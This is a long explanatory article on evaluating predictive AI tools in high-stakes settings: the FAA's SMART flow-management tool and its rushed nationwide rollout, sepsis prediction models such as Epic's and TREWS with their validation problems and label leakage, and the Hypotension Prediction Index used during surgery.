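SMART adds predictive AI to Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which the FAA is developing to replace the Traffic Flow Management System its planners have long relied on. FMDS will use flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to find congestion. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency could test SMART with airlines while it was still developing the rest of the system, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

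Most of the changes officials have described happen before departure. Shepardson reported for Reuters in October that the FAA would first use SMART to reschedule flights airlines had cancelled because of bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and flight paths before aircraft leave. In December, Bedford said the agency was testing SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit.

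It is less clear whether SMART affects aircraft already in flight. The Department of Transportation says that SMART does not actively manage planes in the sky, but FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* quotes Bedford saying at the launch that "we are now making those subtle trajectory changes". He may have meant changes to flight plans. Even if a local manager accepted a new route for an aircraft in the air, a controller would still have to clear it and the captain would have to fly it.

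### From contract to nationwide use in five months

In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth about $875 million for SMART and FMDS. Limited use began on 21 September with flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that the rollout would be slow and that travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas.

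Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the FAA to suspend the tool on the day it launched. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer still joined more than two dozen lawmakers in a letter asking for a pause (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The lawmakers understood that the FAA planned to evaluate the tool for 90 days around Washington before expanding it, and they asked for answers by 19 October.

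On 13 October, a group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART and FMDS. They wanted it to check the FAA's safety risk assessments, plans for testing and certifying the systems, performance standards and training. They set no deadline, and by early December GAO had apparently not announced whether it would do the audit.

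The FAA expanded SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers on 10 November, 50 days into the 90-day evaluation. These centers control aircraft between airports, mostly at high altitude. Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

Three days later the FAA stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights, according to AVweb's *Duffy to Testify Before Senate on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Investigators traced the failure to the FAA's telecommunications network, not to SMART, which some people had suspected because of the timing. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) gives Bedford's account. A technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing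 a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting was faulty. He forced the change through, which flooded the network with signals.

Boston 25 News' *Senate Democrats demand clear-cut answers on what caused grounding of planes* reports that the FAA counted 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed 25-year-old routers. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers. In FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, L3Harris emphasised a different part of the failure, blaming an incompatibility between two types of router that a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. The FAA's analysis is still preliminary, but neither account involves SMART. The FAA also ruled SMART out because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic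 control system.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to Bedford again on 24 November. They asked for the data behind the expansion and for the FAA's plans if SMART fails, with answers due by 30 November. The FAA told the broadcaster CNA that it would respond to the lawmakers directly. No written reply seems to have been made public before Bedford testified on 1 December. He said in his testimony that the FAA was still validating SMART, three weeks after it had expanded the tool nationwide.

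### What 180 rerouted flights can show

When the FAA announced the expansion, it put the average saving at 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, for the 180 flights that planners had rerouted with SMART's help since September. That is three to four flights a day over 50 days, with total savings of 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons. The three airports together handle roughly 2,000 takeoffs and landings a day, so the time saved averages about one second per flight. A small total was to be expected because use was deliberately limited, but it is weak evidence for expanding the tool nationwide.

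The time and fuel figures are roughly consistent. Eighty gallons in ten minutes is 480 gallons an hour, while a Boeing 737 burns about 800 an hour in flight. Many flights around Washington use smaller jets, and some of the time may have been saved on the ground.

Neither Pope nor Ryan reports what the FAA compared the rerouted flights with. If the FAA used predicted times for the original routes, the figures have the same weakness as Alaska Airlines' estimates of its savings from Flyways.

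The average also covers only the rerouted flights. If moving one flight into a busy stream saves it ten minutes but delays ten others by a minute each, the total delay is unchanged. The FAA has to count those delays, although an airline can reasonably ignore the ones to its competitors. The agency would also need to report how many recommendations local managers declined.

A fairer test would switch SMART's recommendations on and off on randomly chosen days and compare the average delay of all flights. But delays vary so much from day to day that small savings would be hard to detect. A standard rule of thumb for the number of days needed in each group is

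days = 16 × (σ/d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily average delay and d is the true saving per flight. With that many days, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the saving. If σ is 12 minutes, which is an assumed figure, the test would need the following:

| True saving, averaged over all flights | Days with SMART | Days without SMART |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23 | 23 |
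| 5 minutes | 92 | 92 |
| 2 minutes | 576 | 576 |
| 1 minute | 2,304 | 2,304 |

A 90-day evaluation split into two halves could therefore reliably detect only savings of about seven minutes or more per flight. Comparing Washington with regions that did not yet have SMART would have removed some of the variation, since bad weather often affects several regions at once. The nationwide expansion made that comparison much harder.

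The FAA could learn more quickly by checking SMART's forecasts directly. SMART predicts how many aircraft will be in each block of airspace, and radar later shows how many there were. The FAA could make thousands of these comparisons a day without rerouting any flights. The comparisons would not be independent, because one storm can throw off hundreds of forecasts at once, but after a few months they would show how often SMART misses an overload and how often it predicts one that doesn't happen.

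Bedford gave the subcommittee an example instead of such figures. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could check this by running SMART on the data available before the storm. But one storm chosen afterwards is a weak test, because a tool that predicted fast storms every day would pass it. The FAA should also test SMART on days when storms slowed down or faded.

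These savings figures don't measure safety. According to FedScoop's report on the launch, SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a safety problem, the formula for a clean test record puts the upper limit on the problem rate at about 1.7%, or one in 60 reroutes. At that rate, a nationwide tool could cause several problems a day. The true rate is probably far lower, but 180 flights are too few to show it.

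### What the FAA and its critics disagree about

The FAA's main argument is that people make every decision. FAA staff review every recommendation, and local leaders can reject it. Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace. Bedford called it "transformational" in the same Reuters report. He told the subcommittee that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centers, and that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project. He said the agency had expanded the project because aviation companies and groups wanted to test SMART on routes outside the Washington region.

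ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes the heads of United, Delta, American and Southwest supporting SMART or their work with the FAA. Their support is relevant because the airlines know how much time they lose to congestion. But they also stand to save money from shorter flights, and United and Delta already buy software from the same supplier. The October letter cites a Politico report in which airline industry officials were more cautious, saying the tool was not "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

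Much of that letter consists of questions that a finished safety review should already have answered. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had formally decided to put SMART into service, who made that decision, and whether officials had completed and signed a safety risk document. They asked which AI models SMART uses and how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data, or during an outage. They also asked whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records such overrides.

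The lawmakers also asked whether SMART falls under the federal government's rules for high-impact AI. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget applies these rules to AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit". Agencies must test such AI before using it, have someone independent review an assessment of its impact, and train its operators. Testing would be optional for the FAA if the rules did not cover SMART. The FAA could argue that SMART does not control traffic if it only helps planners organise information. The lawmakers could reply that rerouting flights controls traffic, whoever approves the route.

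Training is also in dispute. The lawmakers said several sources had told them that frontline safety workers heard about the rollout only days ahead, or not at all. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not judge the tool's effect on controllers. This means the FAA introduced SMART without involving the organisation best placed to report how it changes controllers' work, though it does not show that the tool is dangerous.

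At the December hearing, Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House Transportation Committee, said that if SMART left controllers' procedures unchanged, the labour groups should be saying so, but they were saying the opposite. Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford described the safety officer and SMART's separation from controllers' systems but named no benchmark.

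The lawmakers also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the speed of the rollout. If these allegations are true, the FAA would have less evidence of SMART's faults, because staff who fear punishment are less likely to report a bad recommendation.

One of the weaker criticisms is the House Democrats' worry, in the October request to GAO, that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means that a language model writes something plausible and false. Officials describe SMART as predictive AI, so a badly wrong traffic forecast is the more obvious danger, though the FAA could settle this by saying which models it uses. The critics in Congress are also mostly Democrats opposing a Republican administration's project, which may explain some of their harsher language but doesn't justify the FAA withholding the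 test results.

Dave Riley, who worked at the FAA for more than 20 years and retired as a controller in 2020, is less worried. He told Texas Public Radio that SMART would be "another tool in the toolbox" and that people would still keep aircraft apart. He also doubts that it will do much about the shortage of controllers, which forces many of them to work overtime.

### How advice can overload a controller

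Keeping SMART's software separate from controllers' systems prevents it from sending a wrong instruction to an aircraft or crashing a radar display, but a wrong forecast could still leave one controller with too many aircraft.

Suppose a block of airspace can safely hold 15 aircraft. SMART predicts that 12 will be there at 5 pm and suggests moving three more into it to avoid a storm. If 15 are already coming, the controller gets 18. The number of pairs that could come into conflict is n(n − 1)/2 for n aircraft, so 20% more aircraft raises it by 46%, from 105 to 153. Most pairs never come near each other, but the controller has to notice the few that will.

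Other people can still stop this from becoming an accident. Planners watch for overloads as they develop, and a controller who has too many aircraft can refuse to take more. Neighbouring controllers then have to slow, turn or hold the aircraft they cannot hand over, which gives them extra work when they may also be short-staffed.

The three stages of review may catch a bad suggestion earlier, but how well they work depends on whether the reviewers check independently. If each stage independently catches 70% of faulty recommendations, 2.7% get through all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the second and third stages approve whatever the specialists in Washington send, 30% get through.

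Reviewers who look at the same SMART forecast are unlikely to be fully independent, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. Local managers have the best chance of noticing a mistake, because they know their own airspace and staff. But they may find it harder to decline a recommendation from the national command center than one from their own computer, especially if they must explain refusals but not approvals.

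The lawmakers' October letter cites research on automation bias, particularly among overworked people. Most of the experiments described earlier tested individuals who had minutes or less to decide, so they may overstate the danger for teams planning hours ahead. But the pilots who chose Hanover were not short of time either, and more time helps only if someone uses it to look for what the tool has left out.

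SMART could also make flying safer, because better forecasts would mean fewer overloaded controllers and fewer aircraft circling while low on fuel. But the FAA expects SMART to open up capacity, and if the agency lets airlines fill it with more flights, controllers may end up as busy as before, with less margin when a forecast is wrong. Breeze Airways made a similar choice when it used better weather information to give each dispatcher more flights.

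The FAA will also need a fallback if SMART fails during a storm. Planners can currently return to the methods and software they used before September, but that will become harder as they lose practice and FMDS replaces the old flow system. SMART is built into FMDS, and both come from the same company, so a fault in FMDS could then take away both the forecasts and the basic traffic picture. The FAA could test its fallback by regularly having planners manage a busy day without SMART while the old system is still available if they need it.

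## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Nurses and doctors often have hours to check a sepsis alert, about as long as a dispatcher has to change a flight's route. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and delay is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, and 20% of patients would otherwise die, an hour's delay would mean about one extra death per 125 patients. Researchers cannot delay treatment at random, so the estimate comes from observing patients, and those treated late may differ in other ways.

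Sepsis is hard to recognise because fever, a fast pulse and confusion also occur in less dangerous illnesses. Doctors can't give antibiotics to every patient who might have sepsis, because the drugs have side effects and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. An alert is valuable if it identifies the right patients an hour or two before their doctors would, but it adds nothing if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

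### How a model rescores each patient

Older sepsis alerts follow a fixed rule. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital's alert, which showed a pop-up whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction.

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a learned alternative called the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it reads the latest entries in a patient's record, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100, a method called logistic regression. Epic developed and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic recommended that hospitals set the alert threshold between five and eight, and the University of Michigan chose six.

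In a hypothetical case, a patient has a score of 3 at noon. The score rises to 4 at 1 pm, when a nurse records a fever, and to 5 at 2 pm, when the laboratory reports a high white cell count. Half an hour later, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises to 7, and the software sends an alert. Antibiotics were among the actual model's inputs.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). According to Healthcare in Europe's *Early detection of sepsis with the help of AI*, TREWS also reads doctors' written notes. Staff can see why it raised an alert and then accept or dismiss the alert.

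### Whom the Epic model flagged at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's model before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked its scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations. The model flagged 6,971, or 18%, but only 843 of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value).

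If 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, staff would have to examine about eight to find one case, as University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what seems to be the same approach, but 12% works out to about eight. If staff instead re-examined patients at every high score to find sepsis occurring within the next four hours, they would need to examine 109 patients per case.

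The study covered about ten and a half months, so the model flagged about 22 hospitalizations a day, of which fewer than three involved sepsis. Many of those patients were already getting antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The other numbers can be worked out from that:

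| Sepsis cases | Antibiotics in time | Antibiotics late or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model missed | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

The model flagged 39% of the patients whom doctors treated in time, but only 21% of those they did not, even though the second group most needed an alert. The researchers had excluded hospitalizations in which staff could have received alerts, so the alerts did not cause this difference.

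Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The researchers' threshold of six was also within Epic's recommended range.

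The threshold also doesn't affect the study's other main result, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Epic had a better argument when it pointed out that the model would have flagged 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time. That is about four patients a week, and early treatment might have saved some of them. But staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one.

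### Label leakage

A model can perform well in retrospective tests by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. In the invented example above, the antibiotic order pushed the score over the threshold. A retrospective test would count that as a correct alert, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

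Epic's choice of training data made leakage likely. The company identified sepsis cases from billing records and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had essentially trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

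Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They took 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan and tested the same model three times, each time counting fewer of its scores:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
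| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, counted as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Before any such order, the model did no better than chance. About 4.9% of all hospitalizations involved sepsis, so an alert with a positive predictive value of 5% identifies sepsis about as often as picking a patient at random.

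Blood cultures had the largest effect. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before a culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before a fluid order. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) that her team suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

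Leakage explains only part of the drop. The record contains less information earlier in a stay, so any model will do worse then. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this comparison, more than half of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC between those tests would have happened without leakage.

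The scoring method probably also contributed. The researchers gave each hospitalization its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, when their scores stopped counting, but patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. More scores mean more chances of a high one. If scores were random and independent, with n for the patient with sepsis and m for the other patient, the highest score of all would belong to the patient with sepsis with probability

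n / (n + m)

With a score every 20 minutes, five hours gives 15 scores and 86 hours gives 258, so the probability would be only about 5%. Real scores change slowly, so the effect must be far smaller, but it may help explain an AUROC below 0.5. The result still shows that the model gave doctors little or no early warning, but not that it ranked patients worse than chance at any given moment.

The choice of time window matters just as much for simple counts. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. When any alert during the visit counted, the model caught 41% of sepsis cases, and 31% of its alerts were correct. Those figures dropped to 14.7% and 7.6% when only alerts within six hours of sepsis counted, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

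### What the TREWS study compared

TREWS has a much better reputation, mainly because of a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues in Nature Medicine. The study covered five hospitals and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours died less often than the rest. After adjustment for differences between the patients, their mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

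Every patient in this comparison had TREWS. The study compared prompt responses to an alert with late ones, and a prompt response may be a sign of good care in general. Suppose the alert has no effect at all. Well-staffed wards confirm 80% of alerts promptly, and 10% of their sepsis patients die. Overstretched wards confirm 40% promptly, and 20% of theirs die. With 500 patients in each kind of ward, the result is:

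| | Well-staffed wards | Overstretched wards | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 400 patients | 200 patients | 80 | 13.3% |
| Late or no confirmation | 100 patients | 300 patients | 70 | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation of the alert appears to cut the death rate by 4.2 percentage points, even though the alert had no effect. Adjusting for how ill each patient was would not remove this gap, because it comes from differences between the wards. Doctors may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would push the error in the other direction and make the alert look worse than it is.

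Critics of the study made a similar argument using more than 650,000 patient encounters from two health systems. They said that sepsis patients who had an early lactate test did better, so prompt confirmation might just mark patients who were getting prompt care anyway. The TREWS researchers replied that the critics had assumed unrealistic behaviour by clinicians, and that adjusting for steps in care such as lactate tests did not substantially change their result. This weakens the critics' argument about lactate tests, but researchers can adjust only for what someone recorded, and hospital records rarely show how busy a nurse was. Hospitals would have to assign TREWS to some wards or patients at random to settle the question.

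The study gives stronger evidence that staff used TREWS, since they evaluated 89% of its alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, cites a large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. That low rate illustrates alert fatigue, though the hospitals may have counted responses differently. The commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS. Accuracy probably mattered too, because the developers had tuned TREWS to avoid excessive false alerts.

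TREWS has since received FDA clearance, according to PulmCCM, a newsletter on intensive care.

### What randomised trials have found

A Saudi trial called SCREEN tested a simple sepsis alert in 45 hospital wards with about 60,000 adult patients. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the software alerted the nurse and doctor when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. It used no machine learning. The wards switched the alert on in random order between 2019 and 2021, and the software hid it from each ward's staff until then. Critical Care Reviews calls this a stepped-wedge design, which lets every ward get the alert eventually while still providing a comparison.

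The trial reported that the alert reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days, but the size of the benefit is disputed. An article in Sensible Medicine, a newsletter by doctors, points out that the unadjusted difference was only 0.1 percentage points, or one death avoided per 1,000 patients. A reader replied there that the adjusted difference, about 0.5 points, was the right one. In a stepped-wedge trial, more wards have the alert towards the end, so anything else that changes over time can distort an unadjusted comparison. COVID-19 arrived partway through this trial and could have hidden some of the benefit. The reader is right that the analysis should adjust for such changes, but the result then depends on how well the adjustment worked.

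Trials of whether alerts speed up treatment have had mixed results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial of a machine-learning alert in an emergency department in Thailand. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group. Another randomised trial tested an alert built into electronic records. Staff ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35.0% of patients in the alert group and 36.7% in the control group, and there was no significant difference in deaths or transfers to intensive care either.

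An alert can therefore speed up treatment in some hospitals and change nothing in others. The difference may depend on how staff respond to the alert, or on how quickly they already treat sepsis without one. The main international guideline strongly recommends screening for sepsis, even though the effect of screening on mortality is uncertain (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025, *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*).

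### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It also replaces the billing-code definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Each hospital can retrain the model on its own past patients.

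The largest independent test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used live scores from 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
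|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before clinicians suspected sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

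The important improvement is in the AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis. The old version had ranked Michigan's patients no better than chance at that stage, but the new one ranks them fairly well. The old version also ran silently on the same patients in this study and did worse at every site, with a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%.

The last row of the table makes the results look better than they would be on the ward. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9% of cases, or 42% of all cases. The excluded patients were probably ill when they arrived, and no software could have given much warning, but staff still have to find them without the model's help.

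Some alerts may also have counted as correct only because of the orders they prompted. Under the definition of sepsis used in the study, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. If a false alert prompts a doctor to order both, and the patient has organ dysfunction from another cause, the alert counts as correct. The researchers found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the new model went live, which is evidence against a large effect. But alerts from the old model may already have raised the rate.

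Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The formal start of sepsis may be the wrong target for prediction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives two hours' warning by that definition could therefore alert five hours after clinicians would have started treatment. However, the clinicians were reading cases chosen for a study about sepsis, which probably made them quicker to suspect it than they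 would be on a busy ward.

The evidence shows that the new version ranks patients better than the old one and often warns before clinicians act. It does not yet show that patients benefit, and the validation did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

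### Local checks and the COVID-19 surge

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases with Epic's revised model, and would have caught far fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. Michigan also had a lower positive predictive value than MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. Michigan and Oregon each contributed a single large referral hospital with more complicated patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original version also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

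Before switching on the alerts, a hospital can run the model silently for a few months and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. It should count only scores from before clinicians acted, or leakage will make the model look better than it is. Many hospitals skip local validation. Independent tests are scarce too. TechTarget reports that, up to August 2025, researchers at Northwell Health found only 22 independent studies testing any of Epic's prediction tools.

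A model that passes can still go wrong later, as happened in the early months of COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the original Epic model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

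Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from existing ones getting sicker. This was distribution shift, since the model had learned from patients treated years before COVID-19.

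The researchers did not check whether the extra alerts were correct. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and some did have organ failure from an infection. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against a virus. Even correct alerts could therefore have led busy staff to give the wrong treatment.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many. The hospital could have detected the increase from a daily count of alerts, without waiting for diagnoses. A count can't reveal that a model is missing more patients with sepsis if the number of alerts stays the same, so hospitals also need to regularly review a sample of patients, including some the model did not flag.

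## Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

An anaesthetist has only minutes to act on a warning that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, whereas a sepsis alert often leaves hours. The US device maker Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index for its patient monitors to warn of hypotension (low blood pressure) while the pressure is still normal. In several trials, patients whose anaesthetists used the index spent less time with low pressure. But a trial with 917 patients found no clear reduction in kidney injuries, and critics argue that the index adds little to the pressure reading already on the screen.

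### Why low pressure may harm organs

Doctors usually summarise blood pressure during surgery as the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A reading of 120 over 80 corresponds to a mean of about 93, because the pressure stays near the lower figure for longer. Anaesthetic drugs widen the blood vessels and weaken the heartbeat, so the mean often falls, and bleeding can lower it further. Researchers commonly define low blood pressure, or hypotension, during surgery as a mean below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

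Organs keep their blood flow steady over a range of pressures by widening or narrowing their vessels. Below that range, flow falls with pressure, and the kidneys and heart may run short of oxygen. Patients who have more low blood pressure (hypotension) during surgery are also more likely to have complications or die afterwards. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms* describes this association as well established and the evidence that hypotension causes the harm as limited.

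The association could arise because some patients are sicker than others. Someone with a weak heart is more likely both to lose blood pressure under anaesthesia and to have kidney trouble after any operation. Heavy bleeding lowers blood pressure and also removes the red cells that carry oxygen. In both cases low pressure is a sign that the patient is in danger, but raising it may not remove the danger.

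Raising the pressure doesn't always increase blood flow either. Roughly,

mean arterial pressure = blood flow × resistance of the vessels

A drug that narrows the vessels enough to increase their resistance by 20% can raise the pressure from 60 to 72 mmHg with no change in flow. The reading is then back above the limit, but the organs receive no more blood than before. (Such drugs can also squeeze blood out of the veins and back to the heart, which does increase flow.)

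INPRESS, an early French randomised trial published in 2017, tested whether preventing hypotension helps. In its 298 high-risk patients, keeping blood pressure close to each patient's usual level reduced organ dysfunction after surgery. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) cite INPRESS in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, but still consider it unclear whether reducing hypotension improves outcomes.

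### From the pressure waveform to an alarm

The index analyses the wave that an arterial pressure sensor records for each heartbeat. The pressure rises steeply as the heart pumps out blood, then falls as the blood flows into smaller vessels. The steepness of the rise partly reflects how strongly the heart contracts. When a patient loses blood, the body can maintain the mean pressure for a while by tightening the vessels and speeding up the heart, so the wave's shape may change before the mean does. The index is supposed to detect such changes.

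Hatib and colleagues, several of them from Edwards, published the index in the journal Anesthesiology in 2018. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, describe how the developers built it. They examined 3,022 individual measures of the waveform, called features, and 2,603,125 combinations of them. The final model uses 23, but Edwards has not disclosed which ones. It turns them into a score by logistic regression, the method behind Epic's original sepsis model. In general form, with x for each feature and b for its fixed weight,

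z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₃x₂₃

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score is 50 when z is 0 and reaches the usual alarm threshold of 85 when z is about 1.73. The developers trained the model on selected moments, and the share of those moments that led to hypotension differed from the share in a real operation. The score is therefore not a calibrated probability, and a score of 85 does not mean that the patient has an 85% chance of hypotension.

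When the alarm sounds, the anaesthetist has to work out why the pressure might fall, because each cause needs a different treatment. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues used an alarm threshold of 80, after which the anaesthetist checked other measures on the monitor. If the amount of blood pumped per beat varied strongly with each breath, the patient probably needed fluid and received 250 ml. If the vessels had relaxed, the anaesthetist injected 5 to 10 mg of ephedrine, which raises the pressure, or started a continuous infusion of norepinephrine. If the heart was contracting weakly, the plan was to give a drug to strengthen it. The software is decision support because it gives no treatment itself.

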